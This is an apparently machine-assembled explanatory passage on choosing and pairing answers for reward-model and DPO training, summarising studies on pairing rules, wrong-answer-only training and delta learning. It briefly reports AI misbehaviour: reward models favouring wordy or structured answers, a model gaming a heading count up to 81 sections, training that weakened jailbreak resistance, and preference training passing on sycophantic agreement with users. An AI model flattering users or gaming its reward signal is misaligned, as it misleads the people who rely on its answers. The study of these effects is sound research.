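Most calculations so far assumed that raters compare the same answers many times, which is realistic for ranking whole models. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, most answers appear in only one comparison, so the graph consists of isolated pairs. If each answer had its own separate score, no finite set of scores would fit best, by Ford's condition. A reward model can order answers from different pairs only because it computes their scores from shared features.

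In the Moon example, suppose that an answer's score depends on whether it is relevant and whether it is true. A is both, C is relevant but false, and D is true but irrelevant. Their true scores of 3, 0.5 and 0 correspond to a weight of 3 for relevance and 2.5 for truth. C ranks above D only if the reward model gives relevance the larger weight.

Now suppose that all the training pairs come from other prompts, and that every preferred answer is relevant and true while every rejected answer is neither. Even unlimited labels would determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 5.5. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally, and C and D tie. Connectivity to a test set that includes C and D is zero, because the two answers in a training pair always differ in both features. The reward model would still correctly rank every pair like those in its training data.

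Rejected answers with a single fault would determine the order. With about 580 comparisons in which only relevance differs and another 580 in which only truth differs, the standard error of the difference between the weights falls to 0.25, half the true gap. Each comparison could use a different prompt and different answers, as long as the same faults recur. A dataset with tens of thousands of pairs could plausibly contain enough examples of common faults.

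This works when a fault matters about equally on every prompt. It misleads when a feature correlates with quality in the training data without causing it, or when the feature's value changes from prompt to prompt. For example, if preferred answers are usually longer, a reward model may favour the longer of two false explanations even though the extra text only adds errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes such shortcuts partly to limited preference data, which an incorrect reward function can fit as well as the true one does.

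*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language models acting as judges preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases in the study, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests the other kind of failure, where the right choice depends on the prompt. It takes four answers in different styles and has a language model write a prompt that calls for each style, so an answer that is right for one prompt is wrong for another. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs, and an older one based on Tulu 3 did so in 62.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

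Neither study sorts its pairs by quality, but a fixed bias is most likely to reverse a ranking where the true margin is small. In the Moon example, a bonus of 0.6 for bullet points would put a bulleted D above C, or a bulleted C above B, but would not put any of the others above A.

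## Choosing which sampled answers to pair

When people do the labelling, every extra comparison costs money. A reward model can cheaply score every sampled answer, which ranks them all before anyone forms a pair. Developers then decide how much of that ranking to use in training, and most use very little. A common recipe for DPO is to sample five answers from the model, score them, and train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

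### Five rules for five answers

Of the five answers, answer 1 has the highest reward score and answer 5 the lowest. We can compare what a model learns about the weak answers under each rule by giving every answer its own adjustable score, starting all of these scores at zero and taking one small training step. A DPO pair raises the preferred answer's adjustable score and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, which we count as 1.

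| Rule | Comparisons | Comparisons without the best answer | First movement of answers 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 0 | +1, 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Best against a random other (average) | 1 | 0 | +1, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Best against all others | 4 | 0 | +4, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| All pairs | 10 | 6 | +4, +2, 0, −2, −4 |
| Full-ranking loss | 4 choices | 3 choices | +1.6, +1.1, +0.4, −0.6, −2.6 |

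Only the last two rules put all five answers in order. When the best answer is paired against all others, the four losing answers are tied after the first step and stay tied, because the loss treats them identically. A real network can order these, or any answers that always lose, only by generalising from other prompts.

The full-ranking loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A rater picks the best of all five answers, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. With scores r₁ to r₅, the probability of the whole ranking is the product, for i from 1 to 4, of

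exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + … + exp(r₅))

The last factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison of the two weakest answers. In the Moon example, the three factors are 79%, 51% and 62%, so a rater would put all the answers in the correct order only about a quarter of the time.

Early practice was closer to the all-pairs rule. The InstructGPT team ranked four to nine answers at a time and trained on every pair from each ranking. With four answers, 3 of the 6 pairs left out the best answer, and with nine, 28 of the 36 did.

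### When the candidate set grows to hundreds

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more answers often didn't help best-against-worst pairing, even though the best of 200 answers is usually better than the best of five. They trained four models with DPO: Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a basic fine-tuned version and an instruction-tuned one. The models answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. The figures below are win rates on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled to correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

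The instruction-tuned Llama model had a win rate of 23.8% before preference training. The middle column shows where the lowest score would fall on average if scores were normally distributed.

| Answers per prompt | Expected lowest score | Win rate after best-against-worst training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations below the mean | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.7 | 43.1% |
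| 400 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

To find out which answer was responsible, Xiao and colleagues picked seven of the 200 answers they had sampled for each prompt. They took the highest-scoring answer, the lowest-scoring answer, and the answers closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so the team built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

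The best results came from pairing the highest-scoring answer, or one two standard deviations above the mean score, with a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean. The instruction-tuned Llama model reached 48.2% with preferred answers two standard deviations above the mean and rejected answers two below. A smaller set of runs with 400 answers per prompt shows the pattern in more detail.

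| Rejected answer | Preferred answer: highest score | Preferred answer: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

If scores are roughly normal, about nine of 400 answers lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the 7-point gain in win rate came from replacing the worst answer with roughly the ninth-worst. Moving from there up to an average answer lowered the win rate by only 1 point. The data show that the lowest-scoring answer is a bad choice, but sampling error with 805 questions could be nearly 2 points, so they don't show that two standard deviations below the mean is better than one.

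The team also tried using rejected answers that scored three and four standard deviations below the mean, and found little difference from using the lowest-scoring answer. This is unsurprising because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is usually less than three standard deviations below the mean, so all three rules would often lead to the same answer.

### Why the lowest answer teaches less

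Xiao and colleagues tracked training loss on six datasets. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced the lowest loss but not the best model, which they interpret as overfitting. In their theoretical argument, the gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. They put this gap into the DPO loss and conclude that the loss flattens out, leaving little to learn from.

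This argument mixes up two kinds of reward. The DPO loss contains implicit rewards, which all start at zero, and the reward model's scores only decide which answer counts as preferred. Choosing pairs with a wide gap in those scores can matter only indirectly, if it produces answers so different that the model can separate them by a superficial feature. The lowest of 400 answers might, for example, be cut off or in the wrong language. Learning to avoid such answers lowers the loss quickly but teaches the model little about writing a better ordinary answer. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it.

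Based on their finding, Xiao and colleagues use the highest-scoring of all n answers as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random as the rejected one. Win rates generally rose as n went from 5 to 200, though the instruction-tuned Llama model's fell slightly between 100 and 200. The researchers describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but their results suggest that the difference hardly matters.

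The benefit of sampling more answers is less certain than the comparison with the study's own five-answer run suggests. With 400 answers per prompt, DPO reached 49.1% using a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, but Meng and colleagues had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five answers per prompt.

All these figures measure the quality of generated text, not whether the model learned to order weak answers. The successful rule could even make that order worse while raising the win rate. In a model with a separate score for every answer, if training lowers the score of the ninth-worst answer and never includes the eight below it, those eight end up ranked above it. In a real network, the lower score probably spreads to similar answers, but we don't know how much this would lower the scores of the worst ones.

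### Whether the rejected answer matters at all

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the quality of the preferred answer largely determines the result, while the rejected answer matters much less. They started from a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and used five answers per prompt, drawn from several sources. They sorted the answers by reward model score into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers, then held one side of the pair fixed and varied the other. Each result is an average of three runs.

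| Preferred / rejected tier (UltraFeedback) | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

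The win rate before training was 12.7%. Raising the rejected answer's average score by 5.3 points reduced the win rate by 2.9 percentage points, while lowering the preferred answer's score by 4.0 points reduced it by 10.7. On a second, smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, changing the rejected answer shifted the win rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, and changing the preferred answer shifted it by up to 5.7.

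These comparisons also change the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues ran another set in which they controlled it. With the gap held at about 3.5, better preferred answers raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. When they kept the same preferred answers and widened the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 by choosing worse rejected ones, the win rate rose only from 31.6% to 33.0%. They also cite an experiment by Khaki and colleagues (2024), in which pairing the best answer with another chosen at random worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

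To explain the result, Pan and colleagues work out what DPO would produce with unlimited data if the preferred and rejected answers for a prompt were drawn independently. With W(y) and L(y) again standing for an answer's share of the preferred and rejected answers, the trained probability is proportional to

q(y) · (W(y)/L(y))^(1/β)

They argue that when W(y) is small, the ratio often stays small whatever L(y) is, so changing which poor answers are used as the rejected ones need not change the outputs much.

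That reasoning is about what the model writes, but the same formula shows that the choice of which answers to pair can also reverse the order of two weak answers. In the example below, β is 1, the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, and the two datasets differ only in how often C and D appear as the rejected answer.

| Answer | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected, first dataset | Trained probability | Share of rejected, second dataset | Trained probability |
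|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 78% | 10% | 77% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 4% | 55% | 2% |
| D | 5% | 40% | 2% | 15% | 4% |

The model writes A or B about 94% of the time after training on either dataset, so its win rate would hardly differ between the two. But C ranks above D after training on the first dataset and below D after training on the second. The choice of dataset can therefore have a large effect on the order of weak answers even if it has little effect on benchmarks.

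Pan and colleagues also studied a version of DPO in which the preferred answers are fixed and the model generates the rejected ones as it trains. Because the model's probabilities must add up to one, the downward pushes on answers sampled from it nearly cancel out on average. The training is then close to supervised fine-tuning, which makes the preferred answers more probable, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, supervised fine-tuning on the best answers reached a win rate of 35.8%, and this version of DPO reached 37.6%. Supervised fine-tuning uses no rejected answers, so a model can get most of the gain in text quality without training on comparisons between weak answers.

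The benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used also cover mathematics, factual knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, but none measures how the trained model orders a candidate set.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Xiao and colleagues found that changing the rejected answer could move the win rate by 7 to 11 points, while Pan and colleagues found that it moved the win rate by less than 3. The main difference is the range of answers they tried. The worst answer in Pan and colleagues' data is the lowest-scoring of five, and no member of a group of five can be more than two standard deviations below the group's mean. The rejected answers that lowered the win rate in Xiao and colleagues' experiments were the lowest-scoring of several hundred. When Xiao and colleagues used rejected answers between the mean and two standard deviations below it, the win rate varied by 1 point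 if the preferred answer was the highest-scoring one, and by 4 points if it was two standard deviations above the mean.

The studies also agree that a better preferred answer helps. Xiao and colleagues found that win rates rose as the preferred answer improved, with the rejected answer fixed at two standard deviations below the mean. Both studies found worse results when the rejected answer was nearly as good as the preferred one, although the effect was much larger in the experiments with hundreds of samples.

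Other differences could account for part of the gap. Xiao and colleagues trained on answers from the model itself and used a β of 0.01 for three of their four models, including the instruction-tuned Llama model. Pan and colleagues mixed answers from several sources and used a β of 0.1. A lower β lets a model move further from its starting point. No experiment in either paper varies β and the size of the candidate set together.

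The evidence suggests that a developer who wants better text from five samples per prompt should focus on finding a better preferred answer. With hundreds of samples, it also helps to avoid using the very worst answers as the rejected ones. Neither conclusion helps a developer who needs the weak answers ranked correctly, because using one pair per prompt leaves most of them out.

### Losses that use several answers at once

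Some methods keep more of the candidate set. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, replace the pair with two groups, one preferred and one rejected. Writing s(y) for an answer's implicit reward, the loss for one prompt is

−log [ sum of exp(s(y)) over preferred answers / sum of exp(s(y)) over all answers used ]

When each group has one answer, this loss is the same as the DPO loss. When the model generated five answers per prompt, the team put the top two in one group, put the bottom two in the other, and left out the middle one. If the answers start with equal scores, a training step raises the top two equally and lowers the bottom two equally, so the model learns which group an answer belongs to but not which of two rejected answers is worse.

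The team compared several versions on fixed answers from UltraFeedback, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| One preferred answer against several rejected | 15.2% | 17.3% |
| Group against group | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Group against group, weighted | 20.3% | 20.1% |

Adding only more rejected answers made little difference, but using groups of both preferred and rejected answers helped. This fits the evidence that preferred answers matter more, though the table has no version with several preferred answers and a single rejected one.

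Gupta and colleagues report a larger gain when the model generates its own answers, with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scoring 49.0%, against 40.3% for DPO. They took the DPO figure from a paper by Meng and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues quote 48.2% from that same paper for DPO on the same model, which would reduce the advantage to 0.8 points.

The weighted version contains some information about the order of rejected answers. It splits the answers at their mean reward score and adds α · |S(y) − mean| to each s(y) in the loss, where S(y) is the reward score and α is a positive constant. An answer far below the mean then counts for more, and training lowers its score faster. If every answer's score could move independently, the margin between two rejected answers would approach α times the difference between their reward scores, which would put them in the right order. Gupta and colleagues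 measured only the quality of generated text, so they don't show whether this happens in a language model.

### The case for dropping the middle

Noise in the reward model could plausibly explain why weighting outliers improves results. Gupta and colleagues argue that their weighted loss is robust to noise near the median, where a small error can put an answer in the wrong group.

Five draws from a normal distribution, ranked from highest to lowest, lie on average at 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose five answers have exactly these true qualities, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half that of the original distribution.

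| Pair | True gap | Chance that the reward model orders it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 2.33 | Over 99.9% |
| Two weakest | 0.67 | 83% |
| Middle and the one just below it | 0.50 | 76% |

The middle pair is the least reliable, so a developer who wants clean labels has a reason to drop it. There is less reason to drop the two lowest answers, because normally distributed scores are more spread out in the tails than at the centre. However, Xiao and colleagues note that real scores are often skewed or clustered, and a cluster at the bottom would make the weakest pair the hardest to label.

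Pairs can be useful even if some labels are wrong, because training can average out independent errors over many similar pairs. But if the reward model makes the same mistake every time, adding more pairs reinforces that mistake.

Gupta and colleagues give more reasons not to use every answer. Full-ranking losses need a reliable order of all the answers, which is expensive to collect from people, and applying DPO to every pair takes more computation and may make training unstable. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of leaving out the middle answer, so the case for dropping it rests mainly on the argument about noise.

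### Best against all the rest

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different reason not to compare two answers when neither is the best. They had a model solve each of 450 mathematics problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. Another language model gave each solution a score between 0 and 1. The first phase of training paired the best solution with each of the other seven, which gave 7 pairs per problem instead of the possible 28.

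Mohsin and colleagues say that pairing the best solution with a good one, and the good one with a bad one, gives the model conflicting signals. But the two comparisons are consistent, since the ranking best, good, bad satisfies both. At first, one comparison lowers the good solution's score and the other raises it by the same amount. This is wasted effort if the only aim is to make the model choose the best strategy, but comparing the good and bad solutions directly teaches the model to order them.

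The study is unusual in measuring a whole ranking. After the first phase, models chose the best strategy on 68% to 78% of problems, depending on the model, up from 35% to 46%. The rank correlation between each model's order of all eight strategies and the true order rose from 0.31–0.41 to 0.62–0.71, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

Better choices at the top can't account for all of that. A model that always put the best strategy first and ordered the other seven at random would have an average correlation of only 0.33. To reach 0.71, it would need an average correlation of at least 0.56 on those seven alone. So models trained only on pairs that included the best solution still ordered the rest much better than chance. They may have had some of that ability before the training. The figures also don't show whether the models ordered the bottom two or three strategies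 correctly.

This is probably because the same eight strategies recur on every problem. No strategy was best on more than a third of the problems in any area of mathematics, so a strategy that loses on one problem wins on another, and the model can learn when each one works. Poor answers to ordinary prompts don't come with strategy labels, and a particular kind of bad answer may never be the best in its candidate set. In that case, the same pairing rule could leave the order of the poor answers much less certain.

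The second phase compares solutions that use the same strategy, including pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15, so that the model learns from small improvements. After this phase, one model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult problems, rose from 66.1% to 69.8%. The phase also added rewritten solutions, so the gain can't be credited to the close pairs alone, but it suggests that close pairs can be useful when the two answers differ mainly in the quality that training is meant to improve.

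## Training on pairs in which both answers are weak

Most of the training pairs described so far had a good answer on one side. Two teams built preference data without any good answers and found that models trained on it still improved. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, used only comparisons between wrong answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used answers from models mostly no better than the one they were training. Both teams define weakness by a fixed standard instead of by rank within a candidate set. Yao and colleagues count every incorrect answer as weak, while Geng and colleagues judge weakness relative to the ability of the model being trained.

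### Grading wrong answers

To test whether a model can rank wrong answers, Yao and colleagues measured how wrong each answer was, using a different metric for each of four tasks.

- In Knowledge Crosswords, a puzzle in which the model fills three blanks to satisfy a list of facts, the grade is the share of blanks filled correctly.
- In a shortest-path task, the grade falls from 1 for the shortest route to 0 for the longest. If those are 5 and 15 units long, a route of 8 gets 0.7 and a route of 11 gets 0.4.
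- For short biographies, it is the share of individual facts that retrieved Wikipedia passages support.
- For commonsense questions, it is a plausibility score from another model.

The team had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer each question ten times and discarded the correct answers. They tried three ways of ranking the rest without looking at the grades. One ranks an answer higher if a model repeats it more often, and another ranks it higher if it has a higher probability. In the third, a model judges the answers, either by comparing two of them or by scoring each from 0 to 5.

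GPT-4o's scores were the most accurate. On the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps between its scores, they agreed with the grades 70.9% of the time, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to 20.9% better than random guessing, which would get 50%. Accuracy was 64.1% on the widest half and 39.3% on all pairs, because GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score and the team counted ties as errors. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, its accuracy was 62.4%, excluding pairs where it changed its choice after the team swapped the order. Repetition reached 56.6% at best, and always choosing the longer answer did slightly worse than guessing.

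Four other models (Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, Mistral 7B and versions of Gemma 7B) served only as judges, and none beat GPT-4o overall. Four more datasets, making eight in all, covered harder tasks and new domains. On chess puzzles and a harder set of graph problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores fell to 54.1%, even among the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps.

### The two worst grades

For Knowledge Crosswords, the team also broke down the judges' accuracy by grade, which almost no other study in this area does. They included correct answers (all three blanks right) for comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4o's scores favoured the better answer.

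| Blanks filled correctly | Widest half of score gaps | Widest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 0 | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| 3 against 1 | 89.5% | 94.0% |
| 2 against 0 | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| 3 against 2 | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| 2 against 1 | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| 1 against 0 | 50.8% | 52.9% |

The answers in each of the last three rows differ by one blank, so the size of the gap can't explain why accuracy falls to chance in the last row. GPT-4o could tell a nearly correct answer from a correct one, but not a mostly wrong answer from a completely wrong one. Comparing both weak answers with a third wouldn't reliably show which is better. In the widest tenth, GPT-4o preferred a two-blank answer over a one-blank answer slightly more often than over a zero-blank answer, which wrongly suggests that the zero-blank answer is better than the one-blank answer.

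Llama 3 8B did not have this weakness. It was less accurate overall, but in the widest tenth its accuracy was 60.7%, 66.7% and 64.5% on the three one-blank differences, with no drop at the bottom. These results come from one type of puzzle, and they measure the accuracy of the judge that produces the labels, not of a model trained on them.

### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers per experiment. On new questions, they measured the average grade of the answers that were still wrong, the share of answers that were correct, and calibration error. Calibration error is the gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right, so lower is better. The table shows the results of training on pairs of Llama's own wrong answers, using the tenth with the widest gaps in GPT-4o's scores.

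| Task | Average grade of wrong answers | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.466 → 0.532 | 55.5% → 58.4% | 0.235 → 0.315 |
| Biographies | 0.532 → 0.682 | 2.7% → 7.5% | 0.576 → 0.561 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.312 → 0.357 | 66.9% → 68.1% | 0.053 → 0.020 |
| Shortest path | 0.750 → 0.847 | 14.2% → 29.2% | 0.649 → 0.578 |

Wrong answers became less wrong in every task, and more answers were correct, although these training pairs contained no correct answers. A biography counts as correct if sources support more than 90% of its facts.

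The paper's headline gains are 9.0 points in the grade of wrong answers, 7.0 points in correct answers and 9.4 points in calibration. Each is an average over the four tasks but comes from a different set of training pairs, so no single model achieved all three. Averaged over all the training sets, the gains were 7.4, 4.5 and 4.4 points. The tests were small, with about 63 questions for three of the tasks and 38 for shortest path, so the gains on individual tasks are uncertain.

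Where correct answers were available, training on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer worked better than training on pairs of two wrong answers. Across the three tasks where the team tried it, the best version raised the share of correct answers by an average of 13.4 points, compared with about 6 for the best version using only wrong answers. Mixing the two types of pair gave the best calibration.

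The benefits didn't carry over to every task. Training on shortest paths tripled the average grade of wrong answers on maximum flow, another graph problem, but hardly changed how many answers were correct. On medical exam questions and college science problems, where the team had no way to grade wrong answers, the share of correct answers mostly fell. The training method also mattered on the shortest-path task, where IPO collapsed in four of six experiments and SimPO in all six, though the team hadn't tuned either method's settings.

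### Weak answers over weaker ones

Geng and colleagues started from UltraFeedback and removed every answer written by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. That excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and left Vicuna 33B, rated 1091, as the strongest source. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1103, and Llama 3.1 8B, rated 1176, on the remaining pairs.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers made both models worse, but DPO on the same pairs made them slightly better. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the preferred answers even when they are worse than its own, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If that difference, such as fewer arithmetic mistakes, also separates good answers from very good ones, the model can learn to write better answers than either one in the pair.

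According to the delta learning hypothesis, which generalises this result, the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) can be enough to improve a model even when imitating the better answer would not help or would make the model worse.

Two controlled experiments tested the idea. In one, the team defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings. They trained a model whose answers averaged 5.9 such sections to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two. In the other, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of the 3B model, so no preferred answer could be better than what it already wrote. They also ran both experiments with the preferences reversed.

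| Training data and model | Before | Fine-tuning on preferred answers | DPO | DPO with pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Filtered UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Own answers over the 3B model's, Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Three bold sections over two, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9 | 4.4 | 81.1 | 1.1 |

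The first three rows are average scores on eight benchmarks, and the last is the number of sections per answer. Reversing the pairs reversed the direction of the change, so the gains don't come simply from running DPO. When both answers in a pair had three sections, the number of sections per answer barely changed, ending at 6.1.

The jump to 81 sections also shows a risk, since the trained model got there by making nearly every word a heading. Every label favoured more sections, so the loss kept falling as the model shifted further towards adding them, and the data didn't indicate how many were too many. If the aim were readable answers, a model trained this way would prefer an unreadable page of headings to an ordinary answer, even though the labels were right about answers with two and three sections.

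### A full training recipe

Geng and colleagues next tried the method on Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. The original recipe uses answers from several models, some with around 70 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o score them costs about $10,000. The new recipe took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family, without using a judge to score them. The model being trained had 8 billion parameters and averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks.

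| Source of the pairs | Average score of the preferred model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data, but the 3B Qwen model was weak only on average. It beat the model being trained on seven of the eleven benchmarks, scoring 63.1 against 31.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers that really were better. The 1.5B Qwen model is cleaner evidence because it scored only 66.2 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, yet the model trained on its answers improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

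To see what determines the gain, the team built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Improving the preferred answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, but made little difference beyond that. Pan and colleagues considered the preferred answer more important, but they varied answer quality within a candidate set and mainly measured win rates.

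A positive gap didn't always improve the model. Training a model to prefer the 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 14B or 32B model made it worse. Both answers in each pair were much better than the trained model's own, and training lowered the probability of both.

Safety scores mostly fell too. On one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), training on the 3B and 1.5B Qwen pair reduced the score from 87.7 to 62.3. Geng and colleagues point out that the larger Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so on this measure the preferred answers came from the worse model. This can't fully explain the drop, because the larger Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one (95.0 against 87.0), yet training on that pair still reduced the score to 73.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 data reduced it to 68.7, and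 the team suspects that the prompts common to all these datasets are partly responsible.

### How two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that assigns points to one of two classes. A direction in space represents each classifier, and the closer it is to the true direction, the more often the classifier is right. A student learns from two teachers by raising the probability of the better teacher's label and lowering that of the worse teacher's. When both teachers give a point the same label, the two effects cancel.

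On average, training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. Write a, b and s for the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The student improves at first if

(a − b) · (1 − s²) − s · N > 0

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The better teacher can be less accurate than the student, because only the difference a − b matters. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so N is usually close to zero.

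If a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. If the errors are exactly perpendicular, the better teacher is right in only 61% of the cases where the teachers disagree, so the student learns from very noisy labels.

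The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In this example, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy. If training continues indefinitely, the student turns toward the difference between the two teachers, and its accuracy falls to 57%. The proof explains why weak pairs can help, but not how large the gains are in language models. It also assumes each point has only one right and one wrong label, so there are no multiple wrong answers to rank.

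### Later use and failures

*Olmo 3* (2025) adopted delta learning as a stage in training a family of open models. Imitating certain answers no longer improved the model, but training it to prefer those answers to even worse ones made them useful again. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extended the test to long mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning on a 7B model's solutions made the trained model worse, but the paper concludes that training it to prefer those solutions to a 3B model's still helped.

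Other work has found limits. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training a stronger model, Qwen3 8B, on pairs from the 7B and 3B versions of a search model lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines biases from taking all the pairs from the same two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this kind of training can pass on a tendency to agree with the user, even when the data is unrelated to agreement. Two models differ in many ways besides quality, and the labels favour all of the larger model's habits.

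### When the labeller is unsure

If a labeller is right with probability a and its mistakes are random, the average push toward the correct order is 2a − 1 times as strong as with perfect labels. The number of labels needed to determine the correct order grows roughly as 1/(2a − 1)².

| Labels | Accuracy | Strength of the push | Labels needed for each perfect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's scores, widest tenth | 70.9% | 42% | 6 |
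| GPT-4o's comparisons, same choice in both orders | 62.4% | 25% | 16 |
| GPT-4o's scores, 1 blank against 0, widest tenth | 52.9% | 6% | 300 |

Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic, though. GPT-4o chose the same answer in both orders for only 59.8% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 for only 12.8%, so the position of an answer often decided the result. Swapping the order exposes this bias but not others, such as a preference for confident wording.

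Discarding uncertain pairs gives cleaner labels, but it also removes pairs of weak answers that are close in quality. Yao and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with wide score gaps gave the most correct answers, while direct comparisons gave the best calibration. They suggest that avoiding difficult distinctions harms calibration.

Model size is also an uncertain label for individual pairs. On Geng and colleagues' best dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the size labels 80.5% of the time. Replacing them with GPT-4o's choices lowered the trained model's average score only from 63.4 to 62.9, so the disputed fifth of labels made little difference on these benchmarks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked size labels against known answers and found them right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks, but only about 66% on reasoning. That check could use only pairs with one correct and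 one incorrect answer, which were less than a quarter of the data, so it excluded pairs in which both answers were wrong, where a labeller is likely to be least sure.

### Why better output doesn't show a better order

Both studies show that comparisons between weak answers contain useful information for training. Neither reports whether the trained model ranks weak answers correctly, and we can't infer this from improved output.

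The earlier reward model scores each Moon answer by adding a weight for relevance if the answer is relevant and a weight for truth if it is true. C is only relevant, D is only true, and a fifth answer, E, is neither. Suppose both weights start at zero and the model trains on 10 comparisons of C with E and 20 of D with E, all labeled correctly. If each comparison adds one small unit to the weight of the feature that differs, the relevance weight ends at 10 units and the truth weight at 20.

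| Answer | True score | Score after a short training run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 20 |
| E | −2.5 | 0 |

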